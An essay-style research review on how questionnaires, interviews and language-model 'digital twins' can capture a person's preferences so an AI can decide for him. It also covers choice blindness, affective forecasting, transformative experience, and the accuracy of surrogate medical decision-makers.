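Fred's questioners have been collecting the reasons for his answers and using them to decide how to extend the answers to new cases. A Swedish experiment suggests that those reasons are less reliable than the questioners might hope.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The form was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism now saw their rating beside a statement that it should be permitted. The researchers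 then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones.

People corrected 47% of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of people missed at least one of the two changes. Three judges who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they first said on at least one statement. The undetected changes moved answers an average of 4.4 points along the scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating possible. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the changes than anyone else.

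This makes later endorsement a weaker check. If a questioner shows Fred a summary of his values and he agrees with it and defends it well, he might have defended the opposite summary just as well.

Someone who doesn't notice that his answers have been altered may still have real attitudes. People noticed more often when they had felt strongly about a statement, and most of us trust our own ticks on a paper form more than our memory of a rating. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), a similar study, supports this explanation. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers in an experiment that used a paper trick, but 41% in one that used computers and relied less on sleight of hand. One possible reason is that people are used to computers going wrong. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that Argentine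 participants were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't detect the change, which suggests that some trace of the original attitude remained.

A questioner can use this without tricking anyone. Fred should give his reasons before he sees a summary, and rate his confidence whenever he endorses a summary. The questioner should also test his reasons against further choices. If Fred says he wants Fridays off to be with his children, he should want Fridays off less in weeks when the children are away.

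### Predicting how it will feel

A person choosing between two futures usually imagines how each would feel. Psychologists call these predictions *affective forecasts*, and early research found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them.

People predict their everyday feelings better than this reputation suggests. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, then reported their feelings up to nine times during that day. On average, they overestimated their good feelings by 3 points and their bad feelings by 6. They were less accurate about the coming week, overestimating bad feelings by 16 points.

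But people can make small errors on average and still be poor at predicting which of their own days will be better. When someone predicted good feelings 10 points above their usual forecast, they felt only about 2.6 points better than usual the next day. The forecasts matched differences between people much more closely, since someone whose forecasts were typically 10 points higher than another person's felt about 8 points better. Fred has to predict a difference within his own life, because he is comparing two of his own possible weeks. He may do better than the 2.6-point figure suggests, since a free Friday is a definite event. When Moeck and colleagues had 69 other people predict how the most unpleasant event of the day would make them feel, the predictions tracked differences between events about twice as well as the daily forecasts had tracked differences between days.

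During the trial, Fred's questioners can measure how accurately he predicts his feelings. Each Thursday he predicts how Friday will feel, and on Friday his phone asks him several times how it does feel. Both questions have to ask about the same kind of feeling, because some of the errors in older studies may have come from asking people to predict their feelings *about an event* and later asking how they felt *in general*. If Fred overrates his Fridays by a steady amount, a statistician can correct his forecasts about other free time. He may also want the Fridays for reasons that mood scores don't measure, such as being around for his father.

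### Lives that a person cannot imagine

Some choices lead to experiences that nothing in a person's life has prepared them for. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child is one such experience. She compares the prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who grows up in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she sees it. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. If it also changes what a person most cares about, it is *personally transformative*.

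Her target is the ordinary way of making these decisions, in which people ask themselves what having a child would be like for them. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, lay the argument out in steps:

1. Some decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
2. Before having such an experience, the person doesn't know what it would be like.
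3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't rationally judge how good it would be for them.
4. Someone who can't judge this can't rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to the experience.
5. So people can't make these decisions rationally.

Elizabeth Harman objects to the first premise that a person who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, already has some idea of what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for this person, because the transformation happened earlier. That answer saves the premise but makes it true of only some people. Dougherty and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to far more than parenthood. Accepting a first date has some chance of leading to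 children, so if the argument works, hardly any decision is rational. This is a good reason to suspect one of the later premises.

The second claim is true by definition if it means *complete* knowledge, but partial knowledge can be enough to make a decision. Someone who can't stand soy sauce or anchovies has good grounds for avoiding Vegemite, an intensely salty Australian spread, without ever tasting it. Amy Kind argues that imagination is a matter of degree, and that a person with enough of it could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Building on familiar experiences works less well for someone born blind who is deciding whether to have an operation that would let them see.

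Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Few of us know what torture is like, yet we can all judge that it would be bad for us. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a fairground closet that gives everyone who enters an experience new to them. Thousands have gone in, and all of them valued it greatly. You could reasonably expect to value it too, although nobody could tell you what it is like. We can also learn by watching others, as when a lifelong teetotaller sees that a laughing drunk is having a good time.

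Paul accepts that testimony can be enough in a case like the closet, but parents disagree widely about parenthood. Sarah Moss explains why this disagreement matters. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who go without an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply put her own chances of finding childbirth miraculous at 50%. With parenthood, nobody is sure which differences between people matter. Paul also thinks it would be inauthentic for people to follow survey results over their own sense of what they want. Dougherty and colleagues reply that the results are evidence about whether a person's own preferences would be satisfied. This seems right, provided the people surveyed resemble the person asking.

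Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, sorted existing studies by whether people were predicting their happiness after a transformative event or an ordinary one. The average error was about 0.7 standard deviations for both, which is substantial. They conclude that transformative experiences are no harder to predict. But they had 44 studies of ordinary events and only four of transformative ones, too few to show much about transformative events in general. Their statistical test also treated each participant as a separate piece of evidence.

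Paul argues that a cautious rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't avoid the fourth premise, because even this rule requires knowing how bad the outcomes are. A better reply to the premise is that what an experience is like doesn't always decide the matter. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a trans person for whom *not* transitioning is so bad that they can reasonably go ahead without knowing what it will be like. Paul herself suggests asking whether one wants to *discover* what the new life is like, pleasant or not. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) reports critics' objection that if the unknown feel of an outcome can outweigh everything else, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. Paul's suggestion also doesn't help anyone choose between two lives that are both new to them.

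The third premise is therefore too strong, and people can often make a reasonable estimate. Personal transformation is a harder problem for a questionnaire. Suppose a woman would care most about her child if she had one, and most about her work if she stayed childless. She might endorse either life once she was living it, so her later endorsement would confirm whichever answer the questionnaire gave. A trial period wouldn't help, because she can't have a child for three months and then choose with her old priorities intact. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but somebody has to choose the weights.

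The questioner needs to find out what kind of knowledge the respondent is missing. If Fred doesn't know how a shorter week would affect his pension, the questioner can show him the figures. If he doesn't know what having Fridays free is like, he can try it for a while. If he were deciding whether to become a father, he couldn't try it first. He could draw on the reports of millions of parents, but the questioner could then only estimate his preference within a wide range.

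For some questions, even those reports don't exist. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether he would like to live for 300 years. He can say that he wouldn't want to outlive his children and that he would hate to be in pain. But nobody has lived that long, so there is no testimony or behaviour to learn from, and his own 52 years give him little basis for judging the last hundred. The questioner should record his specific hopes and fears, and not treat his overall yes or no as a measurement.

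### A reliable scale of the wrong thing

Imagine a 20-item scale of generosity, with statements such as "I would like to give away a good share of what I have". Its designers want to measure $G$, how generous a person would want to be under ideal conditions. Unknown to them, the scores mostly reflect $A$, the wish to *appear* generous:

$$X = 0.9A + 0.3G + E.$$

$X$, $A$ and $G$ each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $A$ and $G$ are unrelated, and $E$ is random error with a variance of 0.10. The variance of the scores is then $0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 1$. Everything except the error is stable, so the reliability is 0.90, which most test designers would consider very good. Yet the scores correlate 0.9 with $A$, the wish to appear generous, and only 0.3 with $G$, which the scale is supposed to measure.

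Fred scores 2 standard deviations above average. The best estimate of his $G$ is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, with a 95% band of ±1.87, so he could be anywhere from well below average to near the top. If his questioners went by the reliability alone, they would put a band of only ±0.62 around his score of 2 and conclude that he is exceptionally generous. Adding items would barely help, because even an endlessly long version, with no random error, would correlate only 0.32 with $G$.

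| Check | Likely result | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scale a month later | Correlation of about 0.9 | No, the wish to appear generous is stable |
| Compare it with a second scale of the same kind | Correlation of about 0.9 | No, both scales have the same fault |
| Tell people what charities achieve, then ask again | High scorers still score high | No |
| Ask people whether their score describes them | High scorers agree | No |
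| Compare it with what people give in public | Strong correlation | No, the audience is still there |
| Compare it with a separate measure of concern for reputation | Correlation of up to 0.9 | Yes |
| Let a random half answer untraceably | Their scores are lower | Yes |
| Compare it with what people give in private | Correlation of 0.3 at most | Yes, but there is another possible explanation |

Low private giving might come from weakness of will. A person could want to be generous and still spend the money every time, much as a smoker who wants to quit keeps smoking. The designers could test for this by offering a private, binding pledge to give part of next year's income. People who want to give but keep failing have a reason to sign it, but people who only want a reputation for generosity don't, as long as the pledge stays secret.

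These checks show what the scale measures in most people, but Fred might be an exception. His answers can't be anonymous if someone is going to use them to build a model of him. But his questioners could give him £50 on several occasions and let his friends see what he does with it on only some of them. If he gives away £40 when his friends are watching and £5 when they aren't, the questioners can show him both figures and ask which kind of person he would rather be. He will probably say the one who gives £40, but the questioners are also an audience, and their presence may influence his answer.

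## Predicting a person's other choices from their answers

No questionnaire can cover every decision an AI might make for Fred. He may change employers or inherit a house, and the AI will then face choices that none of his answers mention. It therefore needs a model of Fred that predicts how he would answer new questions. Researchers test such models by withholding some of a person's answers, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with what the person said.

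### Building the model

The simplest method is prompting, which means giving a language model Fred's questionnaire or interview transcript, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer it as Fred would. The model is the same for everyone, and only the text about the person changes. Prompting can be used for any question, including one that nobody has answered.

Regression learns from other people's answers. Suppose 1,000 people have answered 100 questions, and Fred has answered all but the one about early retirement. A regression uses the 1,000 people's answers to work out how much weight to give each of the other 99 questions when predicting the one about retirement, then applies those weights to Fred's answers. Boosted decision trees make similar predictions using a series of trees made of yes-or-no splits, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Neither method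 can predict Fred's answer to a question unless other people have already answered it.

Fine-tuning combines the two ideas. Researchers show a language model many people's self-descriptions and answers, and adjust its weights until it predicts those answers better. Then they give it Fred's self-description and a question, and it predicts his answer.

### What to compare the score with

A model's 60% accuracy in predicting Fred's answers could be impressive or worthless, depending on how predictable those answers were. Researchers use three comparisons to judge this.

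The *item-mean baseline* predicts that Fred will give the average respondent's answer to each question, or the most common answer if the question is multiple-choice. It uses no information about Fred, so if a model can't beat it, there is no evidence that the model has learned anything useful about him. A *demographics-only* model uses only facts such as his age, sex and education, and comparing against it shows whether his questionnaire answers improve the predictions. *Retest agreement* is how often people give the same answer when asked again, which gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining error is noise.

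A model that accurately represented people's true preferences could score higher than retest agreement, because both of the answers compared in a retest contain random error. In the study of whole-life stories, the estimated difference is 11 points.

### Two hours of interview

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; substantially revised November 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later.

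The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and had it predict the person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. They never gave it the answer it was predicting. Park and colleagues also removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and retest |
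|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which was the models' accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. Many readers must have taken it for the share of answers the models got right. The ratio also makes a model look better than it is, because someone who knew nothing about the person and gave the most common answer to every question would score 75%, as the third column shows. The last column measures improvement from that baseline. On this measure, the interview took the model halfway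 from knowing nothing about the person to predicting them as well as their own earlier answers do. That is a substantial gain, and demographics alone provided almost none of it.

Some of the gain came from finding facts in the transcript. Interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and evidence for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview keeps most of the benefit.

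Predictions of personality scores also improved. On a five-point scale, the typical error was 0.65 when predicting the sample average for everyone, and the same when predicting from demographics. Using the interview and survey together reduced it to 0.47. When people retook the test themselves, their scores typically differed from their first ones by 0.30.

The interview and survey didn't improve predictions of choices involving real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was little room for improvement, but the prompted models made none. Their predictions were closer than people's actual choices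 to whatever would earn the most. This matters for anyone who wants an AI to act for Fred, since the games were the only part of the test in which people's answers cost them money.

### Telling Fred from his neighbours

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They took people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, and modelled each one by putting those answers in a prompt. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part.

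Accuracy was 0.748, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means that the prediction and the answer were at opposite ends of the scale. This was only slightly better than the 0.746 from demographics alone and the 0.734 from a prompt with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people. The average was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics. The 500 answers helped the models tell people apart a little better but barely improved accuracy. For example, suppose Fred would answer 2 on a 7-point scale and his sister Ruth would answer 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 for Fred and 5 for Ruth is also wrong by one point each time, but it puts them in the right order.

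Researchers can also calculate a correlation across questions for each person, which is usually much higher. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that children should be safe than that taxes should rise. A model based only on this pattern would predict which of Fred's answers were high and which were low, and would do equally well for Ruth. Correlations across questions therefore can't show that a model distinguishes one person from another.

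Detailed information helped much more in Park and colleagues' study, probably in part because their models predicted attitudes from interviews about similar topics or from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues' models had to predict reactions to new material. The choice of language model may also matter. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, but the other models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

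When a language model lacks the relevant information about Fred, it tends to give the answer typical of people with his profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the attributes of 14,000 respondents to a European survey, including their country and personal values, and had them answer 15 attitude questions. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answers. The profile explained about 19% of the variation in people's answers but around 70% of the variation in the models', so the models greatly understated how much people with the same profile disagree.

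Predictions of this kind are worst for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports that when models filled in personality questionnaires from people's social media posts, they did better for people with middling scores than for those with extreme ones, and more text did not steadily reduce the errors. If Fred wants roughly what most men of 52 want, a model of the typical man of 52 will predict his choices fairly well, but it will be wrong on the questions where he differs from them, which are where he most needs a model of his own.

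### What the models miss

Low correlations could mean that the models miss something stable about people, or that people's answers are too noisy for anyone to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these explanations with data from 2,057 people who answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. (The people came from the same pool that Peng and colleagues used.)

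They split each answer into parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{general tendency} + \text{question-specific view} + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose Fred rates from 0 to 100 how much he agrees that people should work less, even if they earn less. The average answer is 50. Fred tends to answer 4 points higher than other people on every question, and consistently another 14 points higher on this one. Today his answer is 5 points lower because he had a bad night. He therefore answers $50+4+14-5=63$, which is 13 points above the average. Across everyone's answers, Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation in such deviations from the average was stable and 38.8% was noise.

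| Part of the deviation | Fred's figure | Share of the variation | How much of it the language model recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to answer high or low | +4 | 6.4% | About a third |
| Stable view on this particular question | +14 | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | −5 | 38.8% | None, since nobody can predict it |

So noise explains less than half of what the language model missed. Most of the stable differences between people concern particular questions, and the model recovered about a tenth of those. The person's own earlier answer recovered 58%, and it missed the rest because it also contains noise. Averaging two earlier answers with independent errors would raise the figure to about 75%.

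The general tendency in this split is only a person's habit of giving higher or lower numbers across all the questions. Any other stable influence counts as question-specific, even if it affects many questions. If Fred cares about equality, for example, that could shift his answers to ten questions about tax and welfare, and all ten shifts would fall in the question-specific 54.8%. His answers to some of those questions could therefore help to predict his answers to the others.

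Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a form of regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. They gave it the same records that the language model had, along with other people's answers to the target question. It explained 15.35% of the variation in deviations, against 5.28% for the language model, so the records evidently contained more about people than the language model extracted. But even the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable part, so much of what makes people different was either missing from the records or hard to find in them.

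The item-mean baseline beat the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the dataset with repeated answers, the language model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but the item mean reached 92.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the language model, which didn't have other people's answers to the question as the baseline did, but it still shows that a high accuracy alone proves little.

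These findings don't show that language models can never beat the average answer. The newest model that Ahn and colleagues compared with that average was GPT-4.1. They also scored newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on how well they predicted deviations, and none did better than GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues' models, however, beat the most common answer by up to 16 points. Performance also depended on the questions. The question-specific differences that the language model recovered made up 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about which policies people support, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other things. People's stable views varied almost as much on those other questions, so probably their records contained little relevant information, or the model failed to use what was relevant.

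### When fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning seems to help in one of these studies and hurt in the other. In Park and colleagues' study, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B got 69.0% of survey answers right when simply given the interview and survey, and 75.2% after fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues found that two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 models recovered less of people's question-specific views than the originals did. The share of all the variation in deviations that they recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% in one case and from 5.7% to 0.5% in the other.

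Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the models were trained on. Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on, so it could learn, as a regression does, how remarks in an interview relate to each answer. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the model learned more than the usual answers to those questions. By contrast, the first model Ahn and colleagues examined was trained on people's answers to old questions and then had to predict their answers in new studies.

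A third fine-tuned model supports this explanation. Its developers trained it on 170 social science experiments and held out another 40. It explained 7.6% of the variation in people's deviations from the average on the training experiments but 0.7% on the held-out ones, so what it had learned about people did not carry over to new questions. A small model without this training explained 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

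The other GPT-4.1 model, whose recovery fell to 0.5%, fits less well. Its makers tuned it lightly on 500 people from the dataset, and Ahn and colleagues scored its predictions for 1,557 people. If its training included the scored questions, it had the same advantage as Park and colleagues' model and still got worse. The reason may be that it was smaller and had less training data, but nobody seems to have tested this.

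Fine-tuning can also make predictions look more human without making them more accurate about individuals. Before tuning, the predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies varied 63% as much as people's answers. After tuning, they varied 93% as much, but the model was worse at predicting which people held unusual views.

Which method to use for Fred depends on whether other people have answered the same question. If a thousand people have already chosen between a four-day week and full pay, a statistical model can learn from their answers. Park and colleagues' boosted trees reached 72.6% accuracy this way, about the same as the best prompted model. Prompting is safer if the question is new.

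### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how well an LLM could predict what people would do when two obligations conflict, which is very different from predicting their answers to survey questions about religion or trust in government. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour about their priorities, fears, relationships and value conflicts. Each person then answered 25 dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcript.

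GPT-5's accuracy was 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. Although 46 people is a small sample, the confidence interval rules out an improvement from the interview of more than about four percentage points.

The researchers had another language model examine the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. GPT-5 rarely overlooked or misread relevant evidence. In a separate check, the auditing model saw the transcripts and dilemmas but none of the answers. It found relevant evidence about half the time. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.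 A second auditing model largely agreed. No human checked either set of judgements, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

The transcripts did contain information about personality. The interviewer's follow-up questions raised GPT-5's accuracy in guessing people's self-reported Myers-Briggs types, of which there are 16, from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. For example, someone can talk at length about valuing loyalty without showing whether they would drop an unreliable friend.

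Another possible explanation, which the study can't rule out, is that people answered inconsistently. Su and colleagues report no retest of the dilemmas, so it is unknown how often these people would have repeated their own answers. The closest available check is a set of five pairs of dilemmas that present the same trade-off in different scenarios. People took the same side in only 32.6% of these pairs, while random answers would match about 29% of the time under the researchers' scoring rules.

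The paired dilemmas may not have been equivalent, as when Fred decided that a pay cut differs from going part-time. Or people may have had no settled view on many of the dilemmas, in which case no interview could have provided the missing evidence. A retest a few weeks later would help distinguish these possibilities. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the interview would clearly have missed something, but if they repeated only 45%, an accuracy of 0.400 would be close to the best anyone could expect.

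### Adaptive interviews and fixed questions

Su and colleagues compared an AI interviewer's tailored follow-up questions with four standard ones by asking 26 of their participants both sets. Accuracy was 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, made the comparison with more people. They randomly assigned American homeowners to an adaptive AI interview about windows and doors (139 people) or to fixed questions on the same topics (154 people), and had a language model predict each person's ratings of real mailers and commercials. People in the adaptive interviews spoke for nearly twice as long and covered more themes, but the predictions were about equally accurate, at 0.743 for the adaptive interviews and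 0.742 for the fixed questions. Predictions from demographics alone scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the two groups.

The interviewers in these studies were trying to understand each person generally. They followed up answers that seemed unclear, emotional or characteristic, and did not calculate which question would best help predict a particular decision. The results are therefore evidence against open-ended probing, but they provide little evidence about adaptive methods that select each choice they offer to narrow down a specific trade-off. Gwern's proposal to train an interviewer on how informative its questions are also remains untested.

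### Asking about the decisions themselves

When Deng and colleagues added a person's reaction to one commercial or mailer, the accuracy of predicted ratings for the other rose from 0.743 to 0.787. This was a far larger gain than they got from adding the whole interview to demographics. Some of it may come from learning that a person rates all advertisements generously. A similar example produced only a small and uncertain improvement when people ranked three marketing claims, a task that generosity doesn't affect.

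This suggests that questions should resemble the decisions the model will have to predict, as do the results on policy questions and Ellis and Huang's finding that two lottery choices predicted later ones as well as written instructions did. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios with a forced trade-off, questions about what people have done rather than their ideals, and coverage of all the areas in which the model will decide. It is unclear how closely the questions have to resemble the decisions. The researchers' four standard follow-ups already asked about things like a compromise the person had been forced to make, but they didn't improve accuracy.

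If an AI is going to negotiate Fred's working hours, his questioners should ask mainly about jobs and spend little time on his childhood. They could offer him 60 choices between jobs that differ in pay, hours, commute and manager, using 40 to build the model and 20 to test it. They should also repeat some choices a few weeks later, and have other people make the same choices to provide the item-mean baseline.

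Even then, the test would be rough. If the model predicted 15 of the 20 held-out choices, its true accuracy for Fred could be from about 53% to 89%. Most of the studies above take averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so they can detect differences of a few percentage points, but 20 questions to one man are too few for that. Fred's questioners will have to rely partly on how well the same method works for other people.

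### Present answers and idealised ones

A model could pass all these tests and still be a poor guide to what Fred would want on reflection. It could have correctly predicted his first answer about the four-day week, 90% of his pay, but an AI that relied on that prediction would have turned down the 80% offer he later wanted to accept. The better a model is at predicting first answers, the more accurately it reproduces the mistakes Fred makes every time, such as his false belief about his pension.

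A model's errors don't show what a person would prefer if they knew more, even though they often make people seem better informed. Peng and colleagues found that their models tended to answer factual questions perfectly where the real people didn't, and to choose more strategically. The models' answers also showed more willingness to pay higher taxes for better healthcare, and more acceptance of employers who use algorithms to hire, than the real people's did. These shifts came largely from the language model and ran in much the same direction for everyone. An AI that treated such a shift as what a wiser Fred would want would be attributing the language model's opinions to him.

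A better test would have the model predict reconsidered answers it hasn't seen. Fred's questioners could give it his first answers and his reasons, then ask it to predict his answers after he has seen the figures and thought for a week. They could compare its predictions with two new baselines, one assuming that he won't change his mind and the other that he will change it as much as the average person does. Park, Peng, Su, Deng and their colleagues did not collect reconsidered answers of this kind, so their results don't show whether a model would beat either baseline.

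## Deciding for patients from their recorded values

Hospitals already act on guesses about what a particular person would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

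Relatives in this position are usually supposed to use *substituted judgement*, which means making the choice the patient would have made if able to choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which also discusses adults, splits this standard into a factual part (what the patient would decide about her present circumstances if she could) and a moral part (that other people should do what she would decide). The factual part is about a preference idealised under fairly modest conditions. The patient is imagined as able to think and as understanding her situation, but not as having spent years reflecting on it.

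### Lists of treatments and records of values

An *advance directive* is an instruction that people leave in case they lose the ability to decide. It may name somebody to decide for them, or it may be a *living will*, which states which treatments they want or refuse. Doukas and McCullough (1991), in *The Values History*, complained that living wills were too vague to show which procedures a patient had rejected.

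A list of accepted and refused treatments is more exact, but it doesn't explain the refusals. Suppose Fred ticks "no" beside "breathing machine" because he dreads spending his last months attached to one. He then gets pneumonia and needs the machine for four days, with a good chance of full recovery. Anyone who followed his answer would let him die, even though his reason for refusing the machine doesn't apply to this treatment.

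On a values history form, the patient first considers whether length or quality of life matters more, and picks out other important values, such as dignity or comfort. The patient then decides about treatments such as resuscitation, feeding tubes and dialysis, and explains each decision in terms of those values. For many treatments, instead of simply accepting or refusing, the patient can choose a trial that ends after a set time or when the doctor judges that it isn't helping. Doukas and McCullough expected the form to take up to five visits or a year, and wanted doctors to discuss any inconsistent values with the patient.

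The argument for the form's validity is an ethical one, that it strengthens patients' autonomy. In pilot tests, its statements expressed values that patients commonly hold. Neither the argument nor the pilot tests show that decisions based on the form match what patients would choose.

Some items in such questionnaires settle much more than others. Vermont Ethics Network's *Making Medical Decisions for Someone Else* includes a quiz that a relative answers as they think the person would, and then the person answers it too. Here are three of its items, with answers Fred might give.

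| Item | Fred's answer | What a decision-maker could infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you fear losing the ability to think near the end of life? | Very much | A treatment likely to leave him unable to think needs a strong justification | Whether he would rather die than live like that |
| Is it more important that your wishes are followed, or that family and friends all agree? | That they agree | He wouldn't want his daughter to force through his predicted choice against everyone else | Whether this holds if they all agree on something he would hate |
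| You have severe Alzheimer's and can't recognise your family, but aren't in pain. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure your pneumonia. Without it you would die in days. Do you want it? | Probably not | Doctors should probably withhold it in a state very close to this one | What he would want if he still recognised his children |

The second item matters because patients may not want pure substituted judgement. The physician Daniel Sulmasy says in Relias Media's *Nurse-facilitated Discussion Decreases Surrogate Stress* that the evidence now suggests most don't. A relative who asks only "what would Fred choose?" could therefore miss his wish for the family to decide together.

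### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient can't say whether a relative has guessed their wishes correctly, so researchers give a hypothetical case to patients who can still answer and ask relatives separately to predict the answers. In one case, patients imagine that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke and can't breathe without a machine, and they say whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped.

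*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people deciding for the patients, mostly relatives). Surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' choices correctly. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than those who were simply next of kin.

As with models of a person, this figure should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A stroke study with the same main title as the review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports enough detail for this comparison. The study presented four choices to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. The right-hand column is calculated from the patients' answers.

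| Choice | Surrogates who predicted correctly | Correct if one assumes that every patient gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive randomised trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates were less accurate every time than simply guessing the most common answer. The comparison slightly favours guessing, because one has to see the patients' replies to know which answer is most common. The choices were also technical ones that few families discuss. Still, the 96% means only that nearly everybody wants the drug.

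Discussing treatment wishes beforehand seems to help surrogates less than one would expect. The 2006 review found that it didn't make their predictions more accurate. According to *I Wish I Knew*, it seems only to make them less likely to answer that they don't know, so it may just increase their confidence. One exception is a 1997 study of 60 patient-surrogate pairs, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The study is small, but it suggests that the content of a discussion may matter more than whether one takes place.

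People may not follow a written directive even when it is clear. CU Anschutz's *how do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia* describes a national survey about hypothetical patients in hospital. Respondents were more likely to favour comfort care if the patient had dementia, even when the directive asked for treatment to extend life, and leaned towards extending life if the patient didn't, even when the directive asked for comfort. They seem to have put their own view of which lives are worth prolonging ahead of the patient's.

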